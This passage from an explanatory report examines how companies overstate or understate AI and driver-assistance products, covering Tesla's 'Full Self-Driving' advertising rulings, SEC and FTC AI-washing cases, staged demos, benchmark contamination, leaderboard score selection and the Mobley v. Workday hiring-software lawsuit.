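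The DMV reconsidered its position under political pressure. In December 2021, Gonzalez (2021), chair of the state senate's transportation committee, asked the agency in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* whether the beta endangered the public. Gonzalez had seen videos in which drivers appeared to avoid collisions only by acting quickly, but did not know whether the videos were authentic. The following month, the journalist Andrew Hawkins reported that the DMV was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate the software.

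The review moved slowly. In May 2022 the Los Angeles Times (2022) quoted Steven Shladover, one of the DMV's technical advisers, as saying that Tesla had made clear its "design intent" was autonomous driving. That autumn, according to TimesLIVE (2022), Tesla demonstrated FSD to the agency and complained about its choice of consultants. At least two of the consultants, including Smith, had publicly criticised Tesla, and the company wanted an assurance that their views would not bias the DMV.

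When the DMV did take Tesla to a hearing, the case was about its advertising. The agency called the features driver assistance and said that cars equipped with them could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla had given the DMV that cautious description, and the agency used it as a reason to call the bolder description in the advertising misleading. This is close to the first of the two outcomes Koopman had predicted.

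Tesla markets its ride service as "Robotaxi" but continues to benefit from the Level 2 classification. In a filing with California's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, Tesla urged the commission to reject Uber's proposal for further rules on ride services that use Level 2 cars, calling the rules redundant.

### The California advertising case

The DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. In August 2022 it publicly accused the company of misleading consumers, though it says its formal accusations date from November 2023. During the investigation, the state legislature banned carmakers from describing driver assistance in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think a car drives itself. Safety concerns about Tesla's product names were part of the reason, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

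In June 2024, Tesla asked to have the California DMV's false advertising case dismissed. Its lawyers pointed to its many warnings that drivers must supervise the features, and said that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, let the case continue so the DMV could present its evidence.

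Cox heard the case from 21 to 25 July 2025. According to Electrek (2025), the DMV planned to call two witnesses: the officer who had investigated the advertisements, and Smith, as an expert on the language of driving automation. Tesla presented a poll by its own expert. Cox considered both the wording of the advertisements and surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims.

In a proposed decision in November, Cox found both names misleading but judged them differently. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which is openly hostile to Tesla but quotes the decision, Cox did not consider "Autopilot" unambiguously false. But Cox found that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant, undivided attention. Cox said the name followed a tradition of companies deliberately using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some deniability.

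Cox found the name "Full Self-Driving", by contrast, "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. This resembles the defence of puffery, but anyone can check whether a car drives itself. Tesla also argued that the sentence about trips with no action by the driver described its plans. Cox answered that Tesla had written it in the present tense, and noted that Tesla had suggested elsewhere in its marketing that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy.

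Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days, reasoning that the company would otherwise have little incentive to change its marketing. Cox did not order compensation, because the case had not established a measurable financial loss. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales licence.

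Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but used the new label inconsistently, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). It then applied that label throughout, dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing and renamed the feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". It also stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. The DMV withdrew the threat of suspension on 17 February 2026, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

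The judge had called "Full Self-Driving" plainly false, yet the DMV accepted the same words once Tesla added "(Supervised)". The new name is more accurate, but a buyer has to read "(Supervised)" as overriding "Full Self-Driving".

In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

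### Tesla's defence

Tesla has long said that "Autopilot" refers to the equipment in aircraft, which does much of the flying while a pilot remains in charge. This describes aircraft autopilots fairly and Level 2 systems quite well. But car buyers don't train to use and monitor the system as pilots do, and many may know the word only as a figure of speech for doing something without paying attention.

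According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla also argues in its lawsuit that its marketing and manuals repeatedly warn drivers that they must supervise the systems, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing these warnings. If so, few owners could reasonably claim that they weren't told. The DMV responds that warnings elsewhere do not excuse a misleading name in a prominent place. A shopper or a friend borrowing the car may have heard only the name and read none of the warnings.

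Evidence about what people understood is mixed. Germany's transport authority asked Tesla in 2016 to stop advertising "Autopilot", and Tesla responded with a survey of German owners by an outside firm. Fortune (2016) reports that 98% said they understood that the driver must keep control of the car at all times. The survey covered people who already owned the cars, so it is better evidence that the warnings reached owners than that the name did not mislead shoppers. In the California case, a poll by Tesla's own expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. "Partly confused" could include minor misunderstandings, but Tesla cannot easily dismiss a finding from its own expert.

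Tesla complains that the DMV never proved that consumers were actually confused. Cox held that the agency did not have to, because it may act to prevent deceptive advertising before anyone is harmed. The decision establishes that the names were likely to mislead a reasonable person, which requires less proof than showing how many people they misled.

Tesla also raised objections that have little to do with accuracy. According to WardsAuto, it called the term "self-driving" aspirational, argued that California had implicitly approved the names by allowing them for years, and invoked its right to free speech. The DMV's long inaction may make the penalty seem unfair, but buyers could not have learned from that inaction what the car does.

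The defence that FSD would improve is stronger, but later improvements do not make a present-tense claim from 2021 true. Tesla kept updating the software, and Dutch regulators approved a version of it in April 2026. An honest developer might well have promised too much in 2016, when many in the industry were optimistic. In December 2025, however, the DMV stated that the cars still could not operate autonomously.

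Better safety data would not settle the dispute about Tesla's product names, since a system could reduce crashes and still need a human to watch it. Tesla's supporters can point to an NHTSA report that crash rates fell by 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. But Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that the fall was an artefact of how the regulator had handled missing mileage. Among cars with apparently exact mileage for the periods before and after installation, crash rates rose. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after linking FSD to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. An investigation is not a finding that the cars are defective, and the number of incidents is hard to interpret without the distance driven.

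### The crash verdict and the class action

Tesla's marketing also came up in a trial over a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a Miami jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

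At the trial, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor testifying for the plaintiffs, said that statements about cars driving without humans can make drivers complacent. Tesla's lawyers replied that such statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, were about the future, as Transport Topics' *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* reports. The jury also considered the car's design, so the verdict doesn't show how much the marketing contributed.

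The jury found McGee primarily responsible for the crash, as Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses. The foundation argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify the $200 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has asked the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict, and lists the appeal as pending. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and has since settled at least four other Autopilot cases. Those settlements do not amount to an admission, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and risk of a trial.

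In a separate case in California, buyers have sued Tesla, saying they paid for a capability they never received. They focus on Tesla's claim that cars built since October 2016 have the hardware for full self-driving. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of them to sue together as a class. Tesla sells directly through its website, and Lin reasoned that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the self-driving option would have read the description there (Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

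On 16 October 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned that decision. It held that the plaintiffs could not show that every member of the class had seen the statement about hardware, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not address whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the plaintiffs have asked the full court to reconsider.

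If the ruling stands, claims of this kind will be harder to punish. A single buyer may have lost only a few thousand dollars, often too little to pay for a lawsuit against a large company. The DMV avoided this obstacle because it did not have to show which buyers had read which sentence.

### Different names in different countries

Tesla adopted a more modest product name in Europe in response to regulators. In October 2026 it began calling FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American one, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The Dutch regulators who approved the system that April had said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l'arrivée de la conduite assistée en Europe* (2026) reports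 that Germany got Tesla to change the name and promised in return to support rapid approval across Europe.

The European version is more restrictive than the American one, but both require supervision at all times, so "Assisted Driving" would describe either accurately. Tesla could have used that name in the United States, where it typically charges $99 a month for the software, but it kept the more ambitious one. The change in Europe does not prove that Tesla considered the old name misleading, because a company may change a name just to enter a market.

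Ten Tesla owners have sued the company in Beijing for more than 3.95 million yuan (about $583,000), alleging misleading advertising and fraud. They say that FSD cannot do what Tesla advertised and that the company concealed hardware defects. Tesla told the court that some functions work fully, some work partially and others are still in development, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Facing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026). That description is more detailed than the product's name. The court had held only a first hearing by June 2026.

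### Would a more modest name have been enough?

General Motors calls the Level 2 system in its Cadillac cars "Super Cruise". The name is somewhat boastful, but it refers to cruise control, which most drivers already know leaves them in charge. Even so, a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that both Cadillac and Tesla users misjudged their systems' limits, Futurism reports. This suggests that names alone don't determine what drivers believe a system can do.

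The comparison does not show that Tesla's names are harmless, because the products differ in more than their names. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, which may itself encourage them to trust it too much. The institute's president thought both design and marketing might be adding to the misconceptions. A modest name removes one source of error, but drivers also learn from how the car behaves, and a system that rarely fails gives them little reason to keep watching.

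An inflated name can also cause problems for competitors. Smith suggests that Tesla's use of "full self-driving" may have pushed Waymo, which runs taxis with no human driver, to call its cars "fully driverless". Once one company uses such a strong name for a system that needs supervision, a company whose cars do drive themselves needs a stronger one. Shladover feared that Tesla's use of "full self-driving" for unfinished technology would give the whole industry "a black eye".

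## How have companies overstated their AI to investors and customers?

Tesla sold a working driver-assistance system under a name that implied it could do more. US authorities have accused other companies of claiming AI they did not have, or of passing off human work as software's. Depending on the case, the claim at issue was about whether the company used AI at all, how much of the work the AI did, how well it performed, or how much money it would earn for the buyer. Most of the cases ended in settlements, so what follows is largely what officials found or alleged rather than proved at trial.

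### Claiming to use AI

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, settled with two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI, a practice its chair called "AI washing". Delphia told the public that it used clients' data to train AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". According to the SEC (2024), Delphia made such claims from 2019 to 2023 without having the AI it described. The SEC also found that Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting, a way of selling losing investments to reduce a tax bill.

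Clients would have had trouble discovering any of this because they see an adviser's returns but not the software behind them. The SEC can inspect an adviser's records, and staff from its examinations division helped with the investigations.

### Who did the work

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a product that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. But according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), workers entered every order taken by Presto's own version. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, usually in the Philippines or India, who typed the order into the restaurant's system. Software then read the confirmation back to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023,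 still needed a worker for about 70% of orders.

Presto also told investors that Presto Voice had an "automated order completion" rate of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. The rate counted orders completed without help from the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed by a worker overseas counted as automated. Those restaurants used software from another company, Hi Auto, and Presto had not checked the figures Hi Auto supplied. Presto later published an average rate of 85% for its own technology, using the same definition.

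Executives at Presto knew that investors and customers might misunderstand what its AI could do alone. In October 2022, one told colleagues not to mention an automation rate to customers because it "infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Despite these messages, the SEC charged Presto under a provision that requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

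Presto corrected its claims only after learning that the SEC was investigating, and did so over three filings. In October 2023 it disclosed that people entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed a person. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that at most of the others every order needed a person. An analyst who covered the company did not know how much of the work people did until the November filing. By then Presto had raised about $59 million in two share offerings.

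Using people to support an AI system is not deceptive in itself, and at Presto it made orders more accurate. Investors care how much a system relies on people because a company that needs a worker for every order has to pay more workers as it grows, while software can handle more orders at little extra cost.

Prosecutors describe a more extreme case at Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI did everything except in rare "edge cases". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted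 access to the dashboard that showed the rate and told employees the data was a trade secret.

Investors who tried the app might not have noticed. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's 2026 survey of such cases, reports an allegation that Saniger prioritized investors' orders so the service would seem seamless to them. *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI* recounts that the news site The Information raised doubts about Nate's technology in 2022. Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In mid-2026 Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first of its kind to head towards a trial instead of a settlement.

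Elsayed treats invented AI and overstated autonomy as separate types of AI washing. If the allegations are true, Nate fits both. It had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the AI completed almost none of the purchases.

### How well it performed

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss (FTC). According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the gap arose because the model had been tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

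The comparison with a coin toss may be too harsh. The 53% in the FTC's analysis is the share of non-academic, AI-written text that the model classified correctly, and it does not account for how often the model wrongly flagged human writing. A tool that catches 53% of AI-written texts would be much better than a coin toss if it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, but not if it wrongly flagged half of them. Either way, the result does not support a claim of 98% accuracy.

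DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC objected mainly that the company had no evidence that its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had not tested this, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents and advice. A company can therefore get into trouble for making a claim without good reason to believe it, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false.

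### What it would earn

Air AI sold small businesses a package of coaching and software, including "conversational AI" that it said could replace customer service representatives. It also sold licences to resell its services. According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, the company told buyers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and that some could make millions. It promised refunds to those who did not earn a certain amount, typically two or three times what they had paid, but rarely paid them. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000.

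This case has less to do with AI than the others, because people selling get-rich-quick schemes have made the same promises about many products. But AI may have made the promises more believable. A buyer who has heard that AI is replacing office workers has some reason to expect a product that does this to be profitable.

### Apple's $250 million settlement

The largest outcome of 2026 came in May, when Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by iPhone buyers over AI features for its voice assistant, Siri. The plaintiffs said Apple had advertised abilities that "did not exist at the time" and would not exist for years, according to CTV News' *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims*. Apple did not admit wrongdoing.

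Some evidence from outside the lawsuit supports the plaintiffs' account. The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it. Apple may have sincerely expected to finish the features soon, but many customers buying phones at the time would have understood the advertisements to describe what those phones could do.

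The settlement covers about 36 million iPhones bought between June 2024 and March 2025, and owners are to receive between $25 and $95 for each, according to The Next Web. Split among all 36 million phones, the $250 million would come to about $7 each, so owners can receive the $25 minimum only if they claim for no more than 10 million phones. The settlement leaves other lawsuits over Siri open.

### What the penalties show

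| Company | Status of the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Settled with the SEC | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | Settled with the SEC | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto | Settled with the SEC | Order to stop the violations, no fine |
| Nate | Founder charged, pleaded not guilty | Heading towards trial in mid-2026 |
| Workado | Settled with the FTC | Must have evidence for accuracy claims and notify customers |
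| DoNotPay | Final FTC order | $193,000 payment |
| Air AI | Settled with the FTC | $50,000 payment, ban on selling business opportunities |
| Apple | Settled with customers | $250 million payment |

The regulators' penalties are small. The SEC took Presto's poor finances into account, along with its cooperation and corrections. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment against Air AI but suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay, so they will pay less than 0.3% of the total. A failing company may have little to lose by exaggerating, since it could not pay a fine if caught.

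Kubient, an advertising company, told investors that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Quinn Emanuel reports that Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case over accounting fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

These cases are a poor guide to how common exaggeration is. Regulators have mostly caught small companies making crude claims, which are the easiest to disprove. An investigator can count how many orders a person typed, but has no similar way to check whether a model "reasons". None of the regulators' cases above concerns the abilities of a frontier model, and the FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others has not produced findings, so the lack of penalties against those developers is weak evidence that they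 describe their models accurately.

Private lawsuits involve larger companies, but they begin with unproven allegations. Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, counts 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of them alleging that a company overstated its AI. Quinn Emanuel cites a different count, which rose from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. More companies were talking about AI in those years, so lawsuits could have increased even if companies had become no less honest.

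Some lawsuits also follow accusations by people who gain from making them. In early 2024 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, accused the data company Innodata of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. The shares fell by 30% and a class action followed. Weiner, who leads a law firm's securities litigation practice in North America, notes that Innodata clearly does work in AI. Many newer disputes, like this one, are about whether a company's AI improves its profits rather than whether the AI exists.

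### Staged and edited demonstrations

A company can also mislead people with a real result if they draw the wrong conclusion about what caused it. Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen vehicles, released a video in which a prototype appeared to drive along a road, but according to the SEC, it was rolling down a slope. Nikola neither admitted nor denied the SEC's charges over this and other claims, but paid $125 million to settle them.

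Google's video for the launch of its Gemini model in December 2023 is the best-known example in AI. Gemini seems to watch a person draw, handle objects and make hand gestures, and to comment aloud in real time, but Google had given the model still images from the footage and written prompts. In one scene, Gemini appears to recognise the game rock, paper, scissors from three gestures made one after another. According to Google's own account of the test, the model received a picture of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game.

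Google disclosed some of this. The video's description said that Google had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but it didn't mention the still images or the written prompts. A blog post published at the same time gave many of the actual prompts. A Google researcher said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what developers could build. But someone who only watched the video would have thought that Gemini could follow live events and respond without help, the most impressive abilities it seemed to show.

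### Test scores that measure something else

Stanford HAI says companies describe narrow scores too broadly, and its main example is GPQA, a respected science test. Developers have used such scores to support claims of "graduate-level reasoning", but a graduate student also has to decide which questions to ask, design experiments and notice when a result makes no sense.

A model's score can also be inflated because its training data included the test questions. Developers train models on text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and their answers. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. The developer can report the score accurately, and may not know this has happened, but the score no longer shows how well the model would handle new questions.

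Researchers can check whether models have memorised leaked test questions by writing new ones of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so leaked questions did not explain their high scores.

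### Choosing the best of many results

A developer can get a misleading score without any leak by running many tests and publishing the best result. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a chatbot that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1,300 points. The test is imprecise, so each measured rating is the true rating plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution and is independent for each version, the highest of the ten ratings will on average be

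1,300 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,315.

The number 1.54 is the expected value of the largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is positive because the company picks whichever version was luckiest. Each version has only a 16% chance of scoring more than 10 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. The company can truthfully announce that its chatbot scored 1,315, although none of the versions is better than 1,300.

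The advantage grows slowly with more attempts. With 27 versions, the best score would on average exceed the true rating by about 2 standard deviations, or 20 points. A competitor that tests only one version gets no advantage, so it may rank lower even if its product is equally good.

In practice, a company's versions usually differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a normal part of development. Suppose the true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured rating among ten versions would then be about 22 points above the average, and about half of that gap would reflect real quality. Testing the chosen version again gives a fair estimate of its quality, because its luck in the first test does not carry over. The company misleads people if it instead publishes the score it used to choose the version.

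### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

Both problems came up on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard whose operator, LMArena, renamed itself Arena in January 2026. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which developers often cite when they launch a model.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that one of them, Maverick, had a rating of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The rating was for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta disclosed this only in the small print. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

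In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million leaderboard votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also asked unnamed models on the site who had made them. They concluded that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best rating. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much ratings could vary by chance. The ratings differed by 17 points, and several other models ranked between the two copies. One pair is not enough to measure the noise accurately, but a gap that size would not be unusual if the noise had a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the example above.

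The large companies also received more data from the site, which they could use to train models to do well on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. They also trained a model on different amounts of the leaderboard's data. With the largest amount, its win rate on a related test of chat questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it did no better on a test of general knowledge. The model had improved at the kind of question the site's visitors ask, and people could easily mistake the resulting high rating for a sign of broader improvement.

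LMArena disputed several of these findings. It argued that private testing helps developers find the version people like best, that any developer could submit models, and that new votes after a model's release correct a lucky early rating. The last point is right in principle, because the new votes work like a second test, but the correction comes after the developer has already advertised the early rating. Many of the researchers also had an interest in the outcome, because they worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. But other developers could repeat their experiments, which makes the results easier to trust.

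### Exaggerated claims that later came true

Some claims that critics dismissed as hype described later systems quite well. By 2025, Gemini users could point a phone's camera at something and talk with the model about it as they filmed, which is much of what Google's 2023 video seemed to show. The video misled viewers about the model Google was launching, but those who concluded that such a product was far off were also wrong.

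In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, the research group Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. The two results did not contradict each other, because OpenAI had tested a different version that used more computing power. But customers could not buy the performance OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, reached about 25% in Epoch AI's testing in August 2025.

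Presto also later introduced a version of its product called "Pure AI". According to the company's description, reported by Verdict Foodservice, it works without remote workers and hands an order to restaurant staff only when it cannot complete the order itself. Given Presto's earlier claims, a careful buyer would want to see the share of orders it hands over. If the description is accurate, Presto eventually built roughly what it had told investors it already had. When investors bought shares in 2022, the product could not take any orders without a person.

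## When does calling a system an "assistant" understate it?

Presto told investors that its software eliminated human order taking, even though workers typed in the orders. Other companies understate what their software does, often by calling it an "assistant", a "copilot" or a "tool". Whether such a name is accurate depends on how much a human really decides.

### What the words imply

Calling a system an "assistant" suggests that the user gives the instructions, checks the result and decides what to do with it. "Copilot" suggests much the same, with the user as captain, while "tool" implies that the software has no part in the decision. All three words imply that the user is responsible if something goes wrong. They can also affect a company's legal duties, because some laws apply only when software replaces human judgement.

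Many of the same companies also sell "agents" or a "digital workforce", which sound more like employees. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Google's description of agents that "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" and OpenAI's suggestion that using its model is like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". Most people follow an expert's advice because they cannot check it themselves, so OpenAI's phrase encourages a kind of trust that "assistant" does not.

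A company can honestly describe its product as both an "assistant" and an autonomous system if the product drafts letters for one customer and books flights unattended for another. The two descriptions conflict when the company applies them to the same function.

### Advertisements and terms of use

Microsoft (2025) opened its terms of use for Copilot, effective 24 October 2025, with "Welcome to Copilot, your personal AI companion!" In the same terms, it said that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*. After the disclaimer spread online in early 2026, Microsoft called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing. It promised to change the wording in its next update, Office Watch reports.

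That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In its summary of the October 2025 changes, Microsoft said it had rewritten and reorganised the terms and added new ones for shopping and for Copilot Actions, a feature that carries out tasks for the user. Microsoft therefore kept the "entertainment" sentence even as it added terms for purchases. Keeping it looks more like an oversight or legal caution than Microsoft's real opinion of the product.

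Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'* reports that Business Insider contrasted the "entertainment purposes" sentence in Copilot's terms with chief executive Satya Nadella's praise of Microsoft 365 Copilot on a January 2026 earnings call. The sentence applied to Copilot for individuals, while Nadella was praising a product for businesses, which weakens the contrast. But the two products share a name, and few users would know which terms applied to which product.

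ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that people may no longer use Copilot to make decisions affecting someone's employment, finances or legal rights without "appropriate human oversight". It dates the latest changes to 30 September 2026, the same day Microsoft (2026) changed its general services agreement, so it may be describing that agreement. Either way, Microsoft would not need such a rule if people used its AI only for entertainment.

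OpenAI's advertising and terms differ in a similar way. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with the line about "PhD-level intelligence", users were not to rely on the output as "a sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice under its terms, dated December 2024. Both statements could be true, since a knowledgeable person can still be wrong.

Terms of use are weak evidence of what a company believes its system can do, because lawyers write them mainly to limit what the company might have to pay. A user in a forum thread started by lpcvoid quoted a "Non-commercial use only" clause that Anthropic reportedly shows to European subscribers, including those on its "Pro" plan. If the quotation is accurate, the clause limits Anthropic's liability for lost profits. It doesn't show how well Claude does business tasks, which is presumably the same in Europe as elsewhere.

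### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of the "only a tool" argument is a lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts his allegation that one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

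Mobley and the other plaintiffs now challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each employer chooses whether to switch these features on.

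Workday argues that it is a software vendor, so laws written for employers do not cover it. In a March 2025 brief, it compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, which customers buy "off the shelf" and use as they like. It said employers can review every application individually and ignore the AI's output. The software can reject people automatically, but only under rules the employer sets, such as rejecting anyone unwilling to relocate.

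A month earlier, Workday's *The Next Generation of Workforce Management is Here* (2025) had promised to help customers manage a "digital workforce" and described agents whose skills "give them more autonomy". These were other products, some of them unfinished, so the announcement does not contradict the brief. Workday's website is more relevant, because Mobley's complaint quotes its claim that Workday could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "disposition" to mean settling what happens to a candidate's application. Workday could reply that this refers to the employer's own rules, but a customer might well have expected the software to do some of the choosing.

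Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024, holding that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable if an employer used one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly does, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

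Lin also asked Workday about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had meant to discriminate. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what the software does.

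Workday then argued that it "does not recommend" candidates. Lin rejected this in the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), citing a line on Workday's website about "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". That line could refer to recommending jobs to applicants, so the grades are better evidence. Lin pointed out that someone graded "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. Lin also wrote that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically. Workday therefore cannot win just by showing that an employer always makes the final decision.

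Workday has lost several other rulings. In June 2026 Lin held that the company could be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may still win that point. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally harm older people, HR Dive reports.

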